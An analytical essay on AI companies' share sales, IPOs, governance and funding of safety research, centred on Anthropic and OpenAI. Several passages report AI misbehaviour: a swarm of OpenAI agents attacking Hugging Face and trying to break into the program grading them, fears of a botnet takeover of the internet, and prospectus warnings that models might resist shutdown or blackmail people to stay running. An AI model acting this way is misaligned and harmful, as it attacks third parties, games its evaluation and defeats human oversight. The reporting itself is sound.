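| Anthropic, 2025 | $61.5 billion | Several hundred million dollars | Current and former staff with two years' service, up to 20 per cent of their shares and $2 million each |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $500 billion | $6.6 billion | Current and former staff who had held shares for two years |
| Anthropic, early 2026 | About $350 billion | Up to $6 billion | Current and former staff with a year's service |

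Anthropic bought employees' shares itself in 2025, with money it could otherwise have spent on research, while outside investors bought them in 2026. According to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*, the sellers in April 2026 included Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, and her husband Holden Karnofsky, who also works there.

Employees who sold some of their shares still had a financial interest in the price. In the 2025 sale, an employee who reached both limits sold a fifth of a $10 million holding for $2 million and kept shares worth $8 million. Protos puts the share price then at the equivalent of $5.61, and it closed at $97.17 on the first day of public trading. At that price, the remaining shares would have been worth about $139 million. That employee could easily afford to resign but still had a very large stake in the company's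 success.

Recruitment probably changed Anthropic's staff more than the share sales did. The company had a little over 800 employees at the time of the 2025 sale and about 5,300 by September 2026, so more than four-fifths of the later workforce must have joined after the sale. Mills (2026) reported in an earlier *Scoop* that Amodei has wondered whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. One applicant recalled an interviewer asking how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the shares became worthless. Other applicants remembered a more general question about safety and revenue. Such questions may put off people who care only about money, but they aren't a very reliable way to identify them, because some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching and can guess the right answer.

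*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes tension among true believers, people hoping to profit from the listing, and effective altruists, who belong to a movement that urges people to give where their money will do the most good. If the newcomers care less about safety, Anthropic's priorities could change without any resignations.

### OpenAI's promise of compute for alignment research

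The best-documented complaint about resources concerns a promise OpenAI made in July 2023. The company said that over four years it would devote 20 per cent of the compute it had "secured to date" to working out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It had set up a team called Superalignment for this work, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever.

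OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, which could be much less than a fifth of what it used over the next four years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it had secured 100 units by then. The promise would come to 20 units, or five a year. If the company used 50 units in the first year and doubled its use every year, it would use 750 over the four years, and 20 units would be under 3 per cent of that. OpenAI could have kept its promise while alignment research became a shrinking share of its work.

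By most accounts, OpenAI didn't keep even that promise. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work, that the team never received the promised compute and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike had resigned days earlier, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI broke up the team and moved its work to other groups. Time reported that Altman acknowledged Leike's criticisms and said the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it.

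Altman did not say in his reply how much compute the team had received, which could have settled the dispute. Leike's account is credible because it is specific and other people supported it. But he soon joined Anthropic, a competitor that recruits partly on its reputation for safety, so he wasn't a neutral witness for long. After ChatGPT's success, OpenAI was short of chips and had millions of customers to serve, and any laboratory in that position would have been tempted to take chips from a team that had no product to sell. The events don't show the influence of a stock-market listing, which was still years away.

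### Economic research at OpenAI

Another complaint was about what researchers could publish. In December 2025 the magazine Wired reported that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left that year, including the economist Tom Cunningham. Wired's sources said the company had become more reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms, such as lost jobs. In a parting message to colleagues, Cunningham described a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for the company.

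Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered in an internal memo that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects. He argued that OpenAI, as the leading company putting AI into the world, was more than a research institution and had to take responsibility for the results. OpenAI also pointed out that it had hired its first chief economist and broadened its economic research.

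Kwon's answer doesn't really contradict Cunningham. A company that sees itself as responsible for solving a problem may sincerely think it unhelpful to publish research on the problem without a solution. Outsiders then learn less about job losses, whether the company's motive is responsibility, sales or a future stock market listing. Drafts would be better evidence than resignations, especially if they showed that reviewers had approved favourable findings quickly and delayed unfavourable ones of similar quality.

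### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, two months before his first shares there would have vested. He had worked for about three years on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. In a post that soon had more than 115 million views, he accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives".

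Leike had complained about a budget, but Coxon objected to the race between AI companies. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, though he expected the pressure to lead to corners being cut. Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* reports that he thought Anthropic's safety efforts were sincere but believed no company could responsibly build AI more capable than people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

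Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). According to Insider.gr, Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone over the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and said that Anthropic was doing its best but was not on course to solve the alignment of superintelligent systems. The Los Angeles Times reported that Amodei responded with an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down and for independent evaluators to work inside the laboratories.

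Coxon said he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, but he still owned shares in OpenAI. At Stanford University in November, the political scientist Rob Reich asked him why he hadn't given them up. Coxon called them "blood money" and said that he liked money, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. A few days later, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants*, he promised to donate their full value to AI safety organisations, which he didn't name.

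Coxon's OpenAI shares may have made it easier for him to give up his Anthropic shares. They don't give him an obvious reason to exaggerate, since the slowdown he wants would probably reduce OpenAI's value too. He said at Stanford that he wasn't sure he had been right to leave, because he might have achieved more by staying and doing safety research.

### Weighing those who leave against those who stay

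People who resign in protest are the ones who disagreed most. They have a decision to justify, some have a new employer to please, and their knowledge starts going out of date the day they leave. People who stay know more about current work, but they have salaries and shares to protect, and their unhappiest colleagues have already left. Averaging the two groups' accounts wouldn't cancel these biases, because nobody knows how large either one is.

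Statements that run against the speaker's own interest or argument are more useful evidence. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, though his case would have been stronger if he had. Hubinger, who works for Anthropic, said two months before its listing that it had no plan for its most important safety problem. Both statements deserve more weight than Coxon's prediction that the company will cut corners or Amodei's assurance on the day of the listing that it will take as long as safety requires.

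Hubinger's statement is also evidence that shares do not silence everyone who stays. But warning about AI's dangers may be less risky for an Anthropic employee than for someone elsewhere, because the company's leaders issue such warnings themselves and investors may take them as a sign of how powerful its models are. An employee who told the public that a safety team had lost half its chips would be taking a much bigger risk. No current Anthropic employee has publicly made such a complaint about the company's budget, which could mean that there is nothing to complain about or that employees with shares prefer not to complain publicly.

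### Donated shares and research outside the company

Employees' shares could also pay for a great deal of research that no AI company would fund. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Their pledge was worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The pledge is voluntary, so nobody can force them to keep it.

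Anthropic also matches employees' donations of shares, adding three shares for each one given by longer-serving employees and one for each given by newer staff. Protos reports that the lower rate applies to job offers made from 17 May 2024, so it covers most of the current workforce. About half of employees take part, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. The company has also set aside 5 per cent of its shares for a new Public Benefit Fund.

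*Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, a UA.News retelling of a TechCrunch article, uses a share price of about $95 to value everything except the founders' pledge.

| Source of donations | Approximate value | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion at the $83 offer price | A voluntary promise |
| Public Benefit Fund | $80 billion | Nearly 850 million shares |
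| Company's match | $53 billion | More than 550 million reserved shares |
| Employees' pledges | $23 billion | An estimate of what staff have promised |

Together these come to between 17 and 18 per cent of the company, close to Anthropic's own figure of roughly 20 per cent for the shares dedicated to the public good. Other shareholders pay for the fund and the match because their stakes shrink. The 550 million reserved shares are about 3 per cent of the company. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, noted that the match would bring enormous sums to non-profits at a corresponding cost to investors.

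So far employees have given much less than this. In August 2026 they donated shares that Anthropic matched with about 28 million of its own, worth $2.0 billion. The employees' shares were worth about $0.7 billion if the company matched every donation three to one, or $2 billion if it matched them all one to one, so the combined total was between $2.7 billion and $4 billion. KSL reported that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

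Little is known about where the August donations went. Anthropic works with providers of donor-advised funds, which are accounts held by a charity. Donors get a tax deduction when they contribute shares and recommend grants later, with no fixed deadline, so shares can count as donated years before any researcher gets a grant. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the money will go to AI safety research and to groups linked with effective altruism. Some will go to causes such as malaria prevention, and donors have said very little to suggest that any will go to pure mathematics.

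Anthropic's own known gifts include $50 million to the city of San Francisco and $20 million to Public First Action, which supports political candidates who favour AI safety regulation. The company has also committed $200 million to study AI's effects on workers, the subject that caused the trouble at OpenAI.

OpenAI's employees have found it harder to give shares away. Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025) reports that, after donation rounds in 2021 and 2022, they had to wait until November 2025 for the next one, about 18 months later than planned. The non-profit foundation that controls OpenAI held about 26 per cent of the company after its restructuring that autumn, so the foundation's grants also depend on OpenAI's value.

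Even a small part of the Anthropic money could transform AI safety research outside the companies. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, announced $71 million of new funding commitments over six months in 2026, or $142 million at an annual rate. One per cent of the founders' pledge would be nearly eight times that. It would also pay for about a year and a half of the compute that Anthropic uses for safety research, judging by the company's sample week. However much money they had, outside researchers would still need a laboratory's permission to study its unreleased models.

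Donors also choose what to support. In February, Karnofsky argued for approaches that help companies reduce risks without slowing down, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Transformer expected evaluation groups and alignment researchers to benefit, and groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, to probably get little. That may reflect the donors' sincere beliefs about AI, since people who think it should stop are less likely to work at Anthropic. Such giving would still tilt outside research towards questions the company is comfortable with.

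### Whether recipients would depend on the share price

An evaluation group that depends on donated Anthropic shares might hesitate to publish a finding that lowers the share price. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the group spends $20 million a year and gets $12 million of it from Anthropic employees. If a critical report cut the share price by 5 per cent and donations fell in proportion, the group would lose $600,000. If the report offended the donors and they stopped giving, the group would lose the full $12 million. The need to keep the donors' goodwill therefore threatens the group's independence much more than the share price does.

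The share price matters more for planning. A fall of 70 per cent would cost the group $8.4 million a year, and every other group with the same donors would face shortfalls at the same time. Many organisations remember the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022, when its charitable fund failed to pay grants it had promised and some recipients had to return money. Anthropic has real revenue, so recipients are less likely to have to return its employees' donations, but a low share price would still make those donations smaller.

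A recipient that promptly sells donated shares removes most of its exposure to the share price. The shares that Anthropic gives as a match have no votes, but they generally become ordinary shares when the holder sells them to an outsider, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). After selling, the recipient still has a reason to keep the goodwill of people who might give next year.

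METR doesn't accept money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It told Transformer that it had been stricter in practice. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts money from the large laboratories. Several other research groups, including the Center for AI Safety and FAR AI, had published no policy on donations from laboratory employees when Transformer wrote about them in March.

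Such rules don't cover indirect links. In September, the writer Kevin Bass alleged that METR is compromised because its funding can be traced to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, fund Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker, through their foundation, and Bass claims that this money supports METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the allegation without checking it. The couple had moved their Anthropic shares to a non-profit and said that they would not profit personally.

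Even if every link in Bass's chain of funders is correct, it shows only that METR's supporters would have more to give if Anthropic prospered, not that METR changed a finding. METR has reported that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, which the Los Angeles Times took as support for Coxon's concerns. One awkward report can't prove that an evaluator is independent, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that METR exists to flatter the company.

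Employees who pledge shares to charity still have a reason to want the share price to rise. If a longer-serving employee with $10 million of shares pledges half of them, the employee keeps $5 million, and charities get $5 million from the employee and $15 million from the company. For an employee who cares about those charities, $25 million now depends on Anthropic's success instead of $10 million. The pledge makes the motive less selfish, but may also make it easier to believe that whatever raises the share price is good for the world.

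The expected donations are already affecting other people's decisions. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, Jeff Kaufman reasoned that he should probably donate more immediately, because money for the causes he supports would go further before Anthropic's employees could give on a large scale. If many donors do the same and the share price then falls, the groups they support could use up the earlier donations without having received the expected ones.

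## What companies said as their listings approached

Executives know more than most of their staff about a company's priorities, but they also gain more from a successful listing. If expecting a listing changed what they said in public, their statements should have shifted around the time they began to expect it. For Anthropic that was no later than 3 December 2025, when Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) passed on news that the company had hired a law firm to start work on a listing.

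### Anthropic's warnings before a listing was in view

Anthropic's leaders had been warning about AI for years by then. Dario Amodei worked on AI risks as early as 2016, five years before he co-founded the company. In July 2023 he told a US Senate committee that within a few years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks. Earlier that year, while Anthropic was raising $450 million, his sister Daniela had told Vox that if investors cared only about returns, "we just might not be the right company for them to invest in". Anthropic was worth $4.1 billion that summer.

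By mid-2025 Amodei was predicting that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. In an interview for Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*, he said he wanted to speak more forcefully as powerful systems came closer. This could also explain the stronger warnings of 2026, since the models kept improving as the listing approached.

Anthropic's legal purpose has hardly changed. Willison (2026) quotes the first charter, from 2021, in which the company promised to develop AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later charters, up to 2024, use "long term benefit of humanity" instead, and the prospectus uses almost the same words.

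*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), an essay from January 2026, is a less clean comparison because the lawyers were reportedly at work by then. In it, Amodei wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and asked readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He counted AI companies themselves among the dangers, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. Quartz also read the essay as a positioning statement.

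### The September essay

Amodei's next major warning came on 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned and six weeks before the prospectus became public. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies must slow the growth of their models' capabilities. His first reason was recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI was now doing much of the work of building the next generation of AI. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that summer and tried to break into the program that was grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

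He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. They would need government support, because agreements between competitors can break antitrust law.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China's.

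Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, involving evaluators who might embarrass the company but needn't delay its products. The other two steps would delay both Anthropic's products and its competitors'. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would provide more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so the essay gave prospective shareholders little reason to worry.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, while preparing an IPO and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* cited the economist George Stigler's theory that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit.

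The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI business endorsed the essay within 48 hours. They had good reason to oppose a slowdown if it would mainly preserve Anthropic's lead. Their support suggests either that they shared the worry or that all the big laboratories would benefit from rules that newcomers find hard to meet. President Trump rejected a slowdown soon afterwards.

### What is in the prospectus

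Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's October prospectus, or 28 per cent. In SpaceX's, they took up 38 of more than 250 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it or gave it a high degree of autonomy. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports more specific warnings. Models might resist being shut down, or blackmail people to stay in operation. A model that helps build its successor could pass on flaws that are hard to detect. New models could arrive faster than the company can test them, and the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Anthropic also acknowledged that nobody fully understands how regular use of AI affects mental health,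 and that people may discover some of a model's abilities only after its release, as The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* noted.

Anthropic's S-1 lists Amodei's reputation as a risk, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. That gives the company a financial reason to care how investors react to his essays.

Anthropic said on the cover of its prospectus that its duties as a public benefit corporation extend to everyone its conduct materially affects. It warned investors that its decisions might therefore go against their expectations. The warning protects the company if it later gives up profit for safety, since shareholders can't easily complain about something they knew when they bought.

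The prospectus contains much less about what Anthropic will do. It describes guardrails against misuse, programmes that limit some abilities to trusted customers, and $200 million for studying AI's economic effects, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, concluded that Anthropic would take in evaluators but would carry out the rest of the pacing plan only if the whole industry did. None of these commitments sets a minimum budget for safety research. The phrase "Company Purpose" appears 42 times, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, but Anthropic added that it could not assure investors it would achieve that purpose.

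The prospectus differs most sharply from the September essay on recursive self-improvement. Amodei had written that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". Mowshowitz read the October prospectus as making it the core of the business plan, with Anthropic expecting to lose to its rivals if it didn't achieve it. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic means to automate most of its research while people keep control of each new model. But the essay was for the public and the prospectus was for investors, and each is closer to what its audience would have liked.

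### What disclosure law explains

A US company must describe in its prospectus the main risks of buying its shares. If it leaves out an important fact, Section 11 of the Securities Act lets buyers sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them. A later law protects companies whose forecasts turn out wrong, as long as they gave proper warnings, but it doesn't apply to IPOs.

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83. Suppose, with invented odds, that there was a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that would halve the price, and the prospectus didn't mention it. If the disaster happened, buyers could claim up to $41.50 a share, or about $41 billion, so omitting the risk would have an expected cost of roughly $400 million. Including it takes only a paragraph, and nobody can sue a company because a risk it listed never materialised.

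Lawyers therefore include nearly everything, and Jay Ritter, the IPO expert, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks. The 93 pages on their own are weak evidence of either honesty or salesmanship. The law does leave companies some choice, since SpaceX used only 38 pages although it owns an AI laboratory as well as a rocket business. But Anthropic had a special reason to be thorough, because its chief executive had been warning of possible catastrophe for years and shareholders' lawyers would have quoted him if the prospectus had omitted that risk.

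### Whether the warnings are marketing

The oldest complaint about Anthropic is that it exaggerates the danger of AI to sell itself as the answer. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto placed "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" at one end of the range of opinion on the September essay, though he chose to take Amodei at his word. The prospectus gives the complaint some support, because in it Anthropic described its approach as different from a typical company's and presented its IPO as a step towards reducing the risks.

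Anthropic began warning people too early for its approaching listing to have been the reason. Its need for investors' money could still have been a motive, because it has had that need since its founding. In 2023, Vox said that the argument that safety research required raising billions could be called self-serving.

The broader version works only if danger attracts customers or investors, which it might. Investors can take a warning that AI could soon take over the internet as a sign of how powerful the product is, and Amodei told Fortune in 2025 that businesses want models they can easily control. But warnings also put some people off. In June, Axios expected that Anthropic's public-benefit status could lead some investors to value the shares less. Warnings also encourage regulation and protest. *Critics are worried about Anthropic's influence after first day of public trading* (Bond, 2026)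 describes demonstrators outside the company's headquarters on 19 November and says police arrested a handful of them. It is hard to see what Anthropic gained commercially when Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, said in September that the company had no plan yet for making superintelligent systems safe.

Amodei can believe the warnings and also know that they help the company. But if the warnings are marketing, the danger should sound worst in the document written for investors, which we wouldn't expect if they are sincere.

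### Whether the prospectus plays the danger down

In Mowshowitz's reading, by contrast, Anthropic's prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment as a fairly ordinary engineering matter, and understates both the danger and how much the company is willing to sacrifice for safety. He thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible.

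The law partly explains this wording. Companies have to show in a risk factor how a harm would affect shareholders, so they describe even a loss of control over AI as something that "could adversely affect our business". Lawyers also prefer conditional sentences. In one passage, according to the Los Angeles Times, the warning is that advanced AI could pose existential risks "if not developed and deployed responsibly", which is milder than warning of a botnet within a year.

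Disclosure law doesn't explain the tone of the founders' letter to shareholders, where they had much more freedom. They wrote that something as powerful as AI "can be used for ill as well as good" and called Anthropic "deeply values-driven". Hubinger had recently put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. If the founders agreed with him and wanted investors to understand what they were buying, they could have been much blunter.

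Some of the optimism is how Amodei usually writes. In January he said he believed deeply in humanity's ability to prevail, and the September essay opens with cures for most major diseases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that in an essay from after the listing, Amodei asserted that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs, without arguing for it. The listing didn't create the hopeful tone, but the prospectus replaced the specific, dated fears of September with general ones.

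Mowshowitz's criticism is the better supported of the two. The law and Anthropic's past statements are enough to explain why the prospectus includes the warnings, but neither required them to sound ordinary.

### Replies during the quiet period

Before the listing, a Los Angeles Times columnist asked Anthropic about its finances and share structure. The company declined to comment, citing the quiet-period rules. Many criticisms of the prospectus therefore went unanswered while investors were deciding whether to buy, though this does not show that Anthropic had no answers.

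Under the rules, an essay about the dangers of AI is fairly safe because it hardly encourages anyone to buy shares, but a spokesperson who says that safety research is well funded and going very well might be promoting the offering. Statements that go beyond the prospectus or conflict with it could also help shareholders sue. Between June and November, Anthropic therefore had a legal reason to prefer warnings to detailed reassurance. Someone who compared the company's tone in 2025 and 2026 without allowing for this could easily attribute the change to strategy.

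Companies can also use the quiet period as an excuse for not answering questions, since they may still give ordinary factual answers during it. Amodei wrote at length about regulation in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June, the month of the confidential filing, and published another essay in September. If the quiet period allowed those essays, it probably also allowed the company to say how many people work on safety.

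Many newly listed companies stay cautious about what they say for the 25 days after pricing, when dealers must still give buyers a prospectus. For Anthropic, that period ends in mid-December.

### Promises after the listing

Amodei went further on the first day of trading than the company had in the prospectus. He promised to pace both training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary", and not to bend to business or political pressure, Hindustan Times reported. He added that the company's stronger finances strengthened its resolve. On CNBC he called the conflict between safety and progress one of the company's central tensions. He compared AI to a car that had gone from 60 miles an hour to a possible 200, and said Anthropic might drive at 90 while it worked out how to go faster safely, according to the Los Angeles Times.

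Eleven days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation and described what Anthropic was already doing. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* details the company's voluntary measures.

| Date in 2026 | Occasion | What Anthropic would do without waiting for others |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei's first pacing essay | Give outside evaluators lasting access |
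| 26 October | Prospectus | Give outside evaluators access, but leave other pacing steps to the whole industry |
| 19 November | First day of trading | Pace training and deployment for as long as safety requires |
| 30 November | Amodei's second pacing essay | Delay pre-training of its next top model by at least six weeks, and wait 14 days before using a new model for research on its successor's capabilities |

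Anthropic also said it had moved more than 100 people from its main capabilities teams to alignment and safety. That is about 2 per cent of its staff, though a larger share of its researchers.

These measures count for more than the first-day promise because they involve some sacrifice. Models less than six months old brought in over four-fifths of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, so delaying the next one by six weeks could be expensive. Amodei said no security incident had forced the delay. The waiting period is a smaller sacrifice, as it is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to impose on everybody.

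Anthropic committed to more after its listing, which suggests that going public had not made it less willing to slow down. But eleven days is too short to prove much, and the company had not yet had to report quarterly earnings to its new shareholders. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. The best test of that claim will be a delay whose effect investors can see in the company's financial results.

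### OpenAI's postponement

OpenAI has disclosed less for comparison, since its draft prospectus is still confidential and its notice of 8 June left the timing of a listing open, but it has given several reasons for waiting. In late June The New York Times reported that the company was leaning towards 2027. According to Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, one of its main considerations was the performance of SpaceX's shares, which had jumped after their listing and then tumbled. Altman was also reportedly holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion.

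On 11 September Sam Altman told Fortune that, because of what was going on with AI safety, it would be an "ill-advised moment" to list. Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, counted three successive explanations for the same date (valuation, readiness and safety) and noted that the earlier explanations don't make the last one untrue.

OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March, more than three and a half times everything it spent in 2025, so it had no urgent need of public investors' money. It went back to private investors in the autumn, which suggests that it still wanted more cash, but it could get some without listing. Waiting to list is therefore much weaker evidence of its motives than turning down money it badly needed would have been.

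Altman's sentence also has two possible meanings. He may have meant that a listing would get in the way of safety work, that it was a bad time to sell shares, or both. OpenAI's own agents had attacked another company weeks earlier, and a public prospectus would have had to describe the incident at length.

Another remark supports the first meaning. Altman said that OpenAI had put up with its complicated structure, in which a non-profit foundation controls a business, so that at moments like this one it could make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". Few heads of AI laboratories have come so close to saying that public shareholders could be an obstacle to safety. But OpenAI already has shareholders who expect a return, and a listing would mainly add a daily share price and regular public results. Altman told staff that week that the company might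 slow its most advanced work. Doing so at a visible cost in revenue would support his explanation better than the postponement does.

### Who controls Anthropic

Altman's concern about shareholders is one that Anthropic tried to deal with through its share structure. It has five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | One per share | Yes |
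| N | Mainly business partners such as Google and Amazon | Almost none | Yes |
| F (a single share) | The seven founders jointly | 50.1 per cent on ordinary matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain special matters only | No |

Anthropic's governance protects its safety research almost completely against pressure through votes. If every public shareholder wanted the company to halve that research, the founders would still defeat them, because public shareholders can never have more than 49.9 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters. Nor could they replace the board, because the trust chooses most of the directors and the founders can outvote everyone else on the rest. A hostile bidder would face the same obstacle. Founder control ends only about three years after the number of founders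 at the company falls below three.

The founders' special share, which dates only from the IPO, protects whatever the founders decide, and that may not always be research. The original design relied more on the trust. Anthropic told Vox in 2023 that trustees with no shares in the company would eventually elect three of five directors and would choose their own successors, with no veto for executives. The hope was that the trustees could act as a "kill switch". Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust, and that it looks like a sound governance body rather than one for AI safety. Nobody knows what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders had lost interest in safety.

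Employees get their special votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they pledge to charity. This gives more say to people with motives other than personal wealth, but their charities also benefit when the share price rises.

The public benefit fund holds 5 per cent of Anthropic but adds no protection for teams inside the company. Anthropic gave the fund class N shares so that it would not vote. The fund may pay for research elsewhere.

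If shareholders sue Anthropic's directors for spending money on safety that the company could have kept as profit, the directors can answer that its public-benefit status legally requires them to balance the two. That status does much less to make them spend money on safety. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and at a listed company they need 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the first day's closing price, the threshold was about 20,600 shares. Judges also rarely overrule directors who made an informed decision with no personal stake in it.

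The Los Angeles Times compared Anthropic's purpose with "Don't be evil", Google's motto when it listed in 2004. Google's founders also kept control through special shares. In 2011, the US Federal Trade Commission charged the company with deceiving users about their privacy, and Google settled without admitting wrongdoing.

### Pressures that votes don't stop

Lenders can influence Anthropic without votes, because it owes them money whatever its purpose is. Its bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and its riskier debt yields about 8.5 per cent, according to Mowshowitz. If lenders came to see safety delays as a threat to revenue, they would ask for higher interest. On $10 billion of new borrowing, each extra percentage point would cost Anthropic $100 million a year.

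Anthropic's five largest customers provided roughly $8.3 billion, about a quarter of its revenue, in the first nine months of 2026. Many customers can stop spending whenever they like, so they can leave faster than lenders can. A company that holds back a model for safety testing may lose some of them to a competitor that doesn't. Amodei concedes that commercial rivalry can drive a race to the bottom. His answer is a "race to the top", in which good practices at a successful company help it recruit, which persuades others to copy them. But he also admits this works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

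Compute contracts make a pause more expensive. Anthropic rents chips from SpaceX for about $3.1 billion a month, so it would pay about $4.3 billion if they all stood idle during a six-week delay. In practice, it could use the chips to serve customers or do safety research, and a pause in training could even leave safety teams with more compute than usual.

The founders have their own wealth at stake. Bond reported that each sold about $280 million of shares in the offering and kept shares worth about $23 billion at the first day's close. WOKV's *Who is Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic?* puts each founder's remaining holding at around 3.2 per cent of the voting common shares. A decision that lowered the share price by 10 per cent would cost each of them about $2.3 billion. If they keep their pledge to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, about $460 million of each founder's loss would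 be personal, and the rest would reduce what they could give away.

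## How commentators judge whether the research can last

Commentators who ask whether AI laboratories can last usually mean the companies, which is a separate question from whether the research can last. Meta was very profitable in 2025 when it cut jobs at FAIR, its basic research laboratory. A company could also fail while its researchers continued the same work at a university. A research programme is sustainable if it would keep its budget under ordinary review, without unusually generous investors, and that depends only partly on the company's profits.

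### Losses per dollar of revenue

In October 2026 the investment strategist Joachim Klement asked in a Reuters column whether the leading laboratories would ever make a profit. He pointed out that in 2025 Anthropic spent far more on compute than it earned, and its operating loss nearly tripled. In a note on the column, Klement (2026) named advertising as the likely source of profit, as it was for earlier technology giants.

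Jared Bernstein, an economist who advised President Biden, made a similar case that month with a co-author in the newsletter econjared. They calculated that in 2025 Anthropic lost $1.76 and OpenAI $1.60 for every dollar of revenue. That was more than double Uber's loss per dollar in 2016 and more than five times Amazon's in 1999.

These figures were already nine months old, and Anthropic's results for 2026 look very different.

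| Anthropic | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating result per dollar of revenue | −$1.76 | −$0.35 | +$0.08 | −$0.03 |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $0.63 | about $1.40 | about $2.10 | about $1.70 |

By the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's loss per dollar of revenue had fallen to about Amazon's level in 1999, and by the third quarter it was a tenth of that. The comparison with Amazon may still hold for OpenAI, which hasn't published its losses for 2026. OpenAI's revenue is running at nearly $50 billion a year, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026).

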